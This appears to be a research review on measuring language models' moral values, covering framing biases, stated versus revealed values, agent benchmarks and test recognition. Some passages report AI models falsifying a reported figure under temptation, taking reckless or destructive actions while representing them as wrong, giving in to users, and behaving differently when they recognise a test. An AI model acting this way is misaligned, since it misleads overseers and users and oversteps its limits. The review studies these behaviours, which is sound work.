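A model that answers each question from one of three equally likely rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Each ranking is coherent, but no single list of utilities can describe the mixture. A person who sometimes thinks about fairness and sometimes about the number of people helped might choose in a similar way, as Zaller and Feldman suggest people do in surveys.

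The result is compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because a rate under 1% can still be higher than chance would produce. A single ranking may therefore be a good approximation for most pairs of outcomes but wrong for some of the hard ones.

### Which effects have shrunk

Newer models might no longer show these effects. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the most detailed test. It put 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 1.35 million separate requests, with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. Huang kept each story the same and varied how the prompt asked for a verdict.

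A model may lean towards "yes" because of the word itself, its position among the options, or a tendency to affirm what the question proposes. To separate these effects, Huang asked both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed the action, varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and repeated the questions with neutral labels such as A and B. In the table, 0 means no effect, and a model that answered "no" to everything would score −1 in the first column. The next two columns divide that score between the word and its position. The last column comes from the questions with neutral labels.

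| Model, without reasoning | Yes/no effect | Word | Position | Affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −.91 | −.70 | −.21 | +.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −.74 | −.40 | −.33 | +.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −.08 | −.03 | −.05 | +.42 |

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost everything, though the exact figure is uncertain because some of its replies were unusable. This is an extreme form of the bias that Cheung and colleagues had found in older models. The bias almost disappeared with neutral labels, so it had little to do with rejecting the proposals.

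GPT-5.6-Luna would pass a test that only compared "Do you approve?" with "Do you oppose?". But with neutral labels, it tended to choose whichever option affirmed the question. In the ordinary version, this tendency may have cancelled out a reluctance to use the word "yes". The same result appeared with every other set of labels for which Huang ran the full test, so it did not depend on the letters A and B. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern.

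Reasoning reduced the largest effects. It moved the yes/no effect towards zero by .70 in Sonnet 4.5, .31 in Haiku 4.5 and .28 in Claude Opus 5. With maximum reasoning, all of Opus 5's effects were small. But in Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning removed most of the effect of position and left the effect of the word in place. In Luna, it reduced the tendency to affirm from .42 to .22 but hardly changed the ordinary yes/no effect. In GPT-5.4-mini, a moderate amount of reasoning made the yes/no effect worse. A low reasoning setting may make no difference, since Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99% of its replies at that setting.

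The simple preference for "no" has shrunk in models that reason at length, but newer models were not reliably more consistent than older ones. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one effect distinguishable from zero.

People don't seem to share the yes/no bias, but the comparison is less clear for other effects. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether models are more sensitive than people to the wording and order of moral questions.

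### Why easy dilemmas hide the problem

Huang's data also show where on the scale of opinion these effects occur. In a separate set of questions, models rated how acceptable each course of action was. Subtracting one rating from the other gives a stance θ between −1 and 1, where 0 is a tie. The chance of endorsing an action then depends on the stance, on a push m from the form of the question, and on how gradually the model's answers change around a tie, s:

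chance of endorsing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Suppose m and s are both 0.2. At a tie, the model endorses the action 73% of the time in one form and 27% in the other, a gap of 46 points. If its stance is 0.8, it endorses the action 99% and 95% of the time, a gap of 4 points. The push is the same in both cases, but it changes the model's answers much more when the dilemma is hard for the model.

A test full of easy questions can therefore make any model look consistent. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning is probably robust, because it showed almost no effect even though nearly all the dilemmas were close to a tie for it. Gemini 3 Flash also showed a small overall effect, but only three dilemmas were close to a tie for it, and the fitted curves suggest that it has two large biases in opposite directions.

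The ratings were much steadier than the yes/no answers. When Huang changed the scale, wording or direction of the rating questions, the stance typically varied by about 0.14 on a range from −1 to 1. This is evidence that models have some consistent moral leanings. The ordering of the dilemmas was also similar across many of the models, which might be due to shared training text, since the dilemmas were well known.

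Letting a model answer in its own words avoided labels. Another model read each answer and recorded which action it favoured. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and never assigned opposite decisions when both found a clear one. The decisions correlated at about .87 with the stances from the ratings. Open answers or ratings are clearly better than a single yes or no for finding out which side of a dilemma a model takes.

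A model's verdict on a conflict can depend on how somebody tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 37.9% of them, the verdict survived small edits to the text but changed when the researchers altered the point of view. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a first-person account gives clues about the narrator that a neutral summary leaves out. But if two people each describe the same quarrel from their own side, a model may tell both that they were right.

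## What language models say they value and what they do

A company that wants to know how a model will treat customers can ask the model what it values or watch it do a task. Stated values are a model's answers to direct questions, and revealed values are the priorities researchers infer from its choices in a task.

Studies can mismeasure both what a model says it values and what it does. Suppose a model answers that honesty matters more than loyalty, then writes a reference for a departing employee and leaves out a serious complaint. The answer may have depended on the wording of the question, or on training that taught the model to describe itself favorably. The omission may reflect loyalty, kindness, or a judgment that the complaint was unfounded. Researchers have to decide which value a choice expresses, and in many studies the choice is itself an answer to a multiple-choice question.

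### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared the values language models state with the behaviour they choose in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work or religion. For each setting, they asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory. Separately, they asked the models to choose between two descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

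The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. The paper's main figures look much worse, with an "alignment rate" of .56 for GPT-4o-mini and only .18 for GPT-3.5-turbo. This rate is an F1 score, which ignores every case in which the model endorsed the value both times:

alignment rate = 2 × B / (2 × B + M)

The rate is 2B/(2B + M), where B is the number of values the model rejected both times and M is the number of conflicts. Suppose two models each match their own answers in 85 of 100 cases, so M is 15 for both. If one rejects 5 values both times, its rate is 10/25, or .40. If the other rejects 20, its rate is 40/55, or .73. The two real models matched their own answers 85% and 81% of the time, so they were closer in consistency than their rates of .56 and .18 suggest.

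About 70% to 80% of all responses endorsed the value. At that rate, a model's stated values and its choices would conflict 32% to 42% of the time if they were unrelated. Most of the models conflicted less often, so they were fairly consistent. GPT-3.5-turbo was an exception. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, it disagreed with a value and then chose the behaviour expressing it, so it may have favoured descriptions that express a value, whatever the value was.

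Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one, a model rejected "social power" as a value in Indian workplaces, then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Many managers who don't particularly value power also do these things. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) adds that multiple-choice questions and prompts that mention the value can't capture gaps that appear in open conversation.

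### Value rankings as a warning sign

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, used harder choices. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 3,000 dilemmas for AI systems. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting down the second AI would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. Claude also listed the values behind each option and sorted them into 16 classes, which the researchers had based on principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Chiu and colleagues treated each choice as a match between values and ranked the values with Elo ratings, as in chess.

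They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. The correlation between these stated rankings and the rankings revealed by the models' choices in the dilemmas was −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, neither correlation reliably differs from zero, so the stated rankings did not help predict the models' choices, but they were not clearly the reverse of them either.

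A revealed ranking depends on which dilemmas the model is given. If the options that violate privacy are especially flagrant, such as secretly reading someone's medical records for a small benefit, the model will usually choose privacy even if it otherwise gives privacy little weight. A question about privacy in the abstract includes no such details, so the stated and revealed rankings can differ without either being wrong.

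The researchers then tested whether revealed values predict risky behaviour. Within the dilemmas, choices that expressed truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve seeking power. This is weak evidence because Claude labelled both the values and the risky behaviours, and an action that looks truthful will rarely also look like power-seeking, whichever model chooses it.

The better test used HarmBench, which measures how well models resist attempts to get help with things like cybercrime and biological weapons. Among 28 models, those that ranked privacy, truthfulness and respect higher were safer (correlations of .40 to .51), while those that ranked care, learning and sustainability higher were less safe (−.48 to −.55). Six of the 16 values tested were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. Only sustainability would clearly remain significant after a strict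 correction for the number of tests, and it has no obvious connection with cybercrime. Perhaps developers who train hard against misuse also happen to produce models that protect privacy. The rankings could still be a useful warning sign in that case, but nobody has yet used them to predict the safety of new models.

### Asking about one specific behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on personality and self-control, then tasks from psychology. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it gave in. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, about what chance would produce. An instruction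 to be agreeable raised the models' agreeableness scores a great deal but barely affected how often they gave in.

Broad personality traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked about the behaviour itself, for example whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this card game. They tested 11 models, each with 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and background instructions. The table shows how well answers predicted behaviour across those combinations.

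| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting confidence accurately | .67 | .53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | .47 | −.07 |
| Taking risks in the card game | .22 | .12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, models' answers had an average correlation of .40 with the first three behaviours, similar to the correlation between people's intentions and their actions. But a model's answers were still in the text it was continuing when it did the task, so they could have acted as an instruction. There is a similar problem with the students who chose between imaginary mice just after rating dilemmas. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall link between answers and behaviour.

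The last row is negative because models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. The researchers had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern.

These correlations compare one model with itself under different settings. Someone choosing between models needs to know how they differ from one another, and the evidence on that is worse. Contreras found almost no link between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their writing. The study also used other language models as judges. On the scale for how much a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but at .18 with people's. The difference was only just significant (p = .04). If it is real, a researcher who relies on AI judges could conclude that a questionnaire works when people's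 ratings would not support that.

*Knowing But Not Doing* found that the values people and models report on questionnaires correspond only weakly to their choices in scenarios, so people are not a high standard for judging whether models' choices match their reported values.

### Models with tools and a job

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests the values of agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out a task in many steps. It contains 394 simulated software environments and 4,335 tasks. In each task, two values conflict, but the conflict isn't stated. Psychologists checked the tasks, and an AI judge scored how far each agent acted on either value. The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, the value profiles from the two formats differed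 considerably.

On the moral foundations, the agents scored highest for loyalty (8.0 on average), followed by care (6.4), and lowest for purity (5.0). In the MFQ results, other models scored much lower for loyalty than for care and fairness. Agents spend most of their time carrying out instructions, and perhaps the judge often counted this as loyalty.

The scores also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. Kimi K2.5 scored 3.5 for purity in one harness and 7.0 in another. Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model, but they compare shifts in single values with differences between models' averages over many values, which are naturally smaller. On purity alone, the models ranged from 3.3 to 8.4. The researchers also seem to have run each task only once per model, so some of the shifts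 may be noise. Even so, a company that tests a model in one harness and uses it in another could get a different moral profile.

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested how much of the gap between judging and acting is due to temptation. In one of 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. A wait below 30 would bring a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. A small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When told that it was Dana, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

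Reblitz-Richardson also wrote versions of the scenarios without the temptation. Among scenarios selected because the model's actions were mixed or contradicted its judgment, there were 19% with the temptation and 10% without it in which the model usually chose the option it had judged wrong. The 10% figure is fairly high partly because the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately by giving a single letter. The difference is uncertain (95% interval about 0 to 19 percentage points), but a finer measure based on the model's probabilities showed a clearer effect.

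Of the five models in the main comparison, only OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a detectable gap. Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same starting point as Meta's model, had no detectable gap. The gap therefore seems to depend on the later stages of training, at least in small models.

Larger models also show signs of a gap between what they say they value and what they do. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that the model represents these actions as transgressions while carrying them out, so asking such a model whether the actions are wrong would not reveal the problem. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act as agents, though much of its evidence comes from stress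 tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

### Values in real conversations

Researchers can study what users ask instead of inventing situations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the conversations and list the values in each reply. If a user complained that a job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the list might include "personal agency".

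The analysis identified 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. The most common were helpfulness (23% of conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. Claude supported the user's values in 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5%, mostly when people wanted harmful or unethical content. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value a fifth of the time. This could be good service or flattery.

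The percentages are hard to interpret. Nearly every reply presumably tried to help, so the 23% probably measures how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed helpfulness rather than how often replies showed it. Human reviewers found that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but approving a label is much easier than arriving at it independently. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using Claude to judge Claude may introduce bias.

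Users also choose the subjects. If many more people ask for relationship advice next month, "healthy boundaries" will become more common even if the model hasn't changed. A fair comparison between two models would therefore need similar requests to both. Developers also can't use the method before a model's release. The method is better at finding problems nobody thought to test for. Rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" led the researchers to conversations in which users may have got around Claude's safeguards.

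### When a model recognises a test

People tend to give more socially approved answers when they think someone may judge them. Language models also tend to describe themselves in flattering terms, and a questionnaire is easy to recognise as a test. Researchers can disguise a test as an ordinary task, but a model may still notice that a company in it is fictional or the temptation too convenient. If training has rewarded good conduct mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may behave better in them without intending to deceive anyone.

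Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate will be 6%, while the rate in real use could be 10%.

To measure whether models recognize that they are being tested, researchers have asked them afterwards, counted their unprompted remarks about it, and examined their internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure for Opus 4.7, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report, gives one for Mythos Preview.

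| Model | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Identified the test when asked | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Identified the test when asked | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mentioned it unprompted | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentioned it unprompted | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mentioned it in one alignment evaluation | about 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of suspecting a test | about 29% |

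The ability to identify tests more than tripled between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but a developer who only counted remarks about being tested would have concluded that the problem shrank. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks to be extremely rare in its tests, but treats their frequency as a lower bound on test recognition, since models can recognize a test without saying so.

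The rates are not comparable across studies. A model that identifies 45% of tests but also mistakes 40% of real conversations for tests can hardly tell the two apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that changing which model produced the real-use transcripts could change which models appeared best at recognising tests. Questions that worked well for one model were sometimes nearly useless for another.

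Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Good results in a task are therefore less reassuring if the task was easy to recognise as a test.

### Choosing between questionnaires and tasks

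The best argument for questionnaires is that developers can use them to notice change with little effort. A developer can give every new version the MFQ a hundred times, which takes 3,000 short replies and no judge. If the purity score halves, as it nearly did between two versions of DeepSeek's model, the developer knows that something in training changed the model's answers, even without knowing what the score predicts. Everyone can use the same items, so the results are easy to compare. The results on reporting confidence also suggest that narrow questions can predict some behaviour across conversations.

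Tasks are more direct than questionnaires because they sample the conduct people care about. A shop that wants a model to handle refunds can test it on a few hundred realistic requests and see how it treats polite, angry and dishonest customers. The shop doesn't have to assume that a fairness score means the same for a model as for a person. The results may not apply to other work or another harness, and realistic tasks take more work to build and judge. But for deciding whether to use a model for a particular job, I think tasks are clearly the better choice, with questionnaires as an occasional check for unexpected changes.

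A good result on a task still doesn't show why the model acted well. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to do so based on morally relevant considerations. They argue that testing competence is critical for predicting what a model will do in future. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision that requires such evidence first.

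Haas and colleagues propose combining adversarial tests with confirmatory ones. They also want tests to allow for the many considerations in a moral decision and for moral disagreement among users around the world. In the kidney comparisons, for instance, a competent model's choice might change when a patient's expected years of life change, but it should not change when the same two patient descriptions are given in the opposite order.

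Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence more simply as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. The difference matters when following a principle leads to bad results. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning about the stakes before acting brought OLMo-3's choices closer to its own moral judgments, which looks like competence. But in further scenarios, where following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present, the same reasoning still made the model more likely to follow the rule. Tests in which the rule always protects people would not have revealed this.
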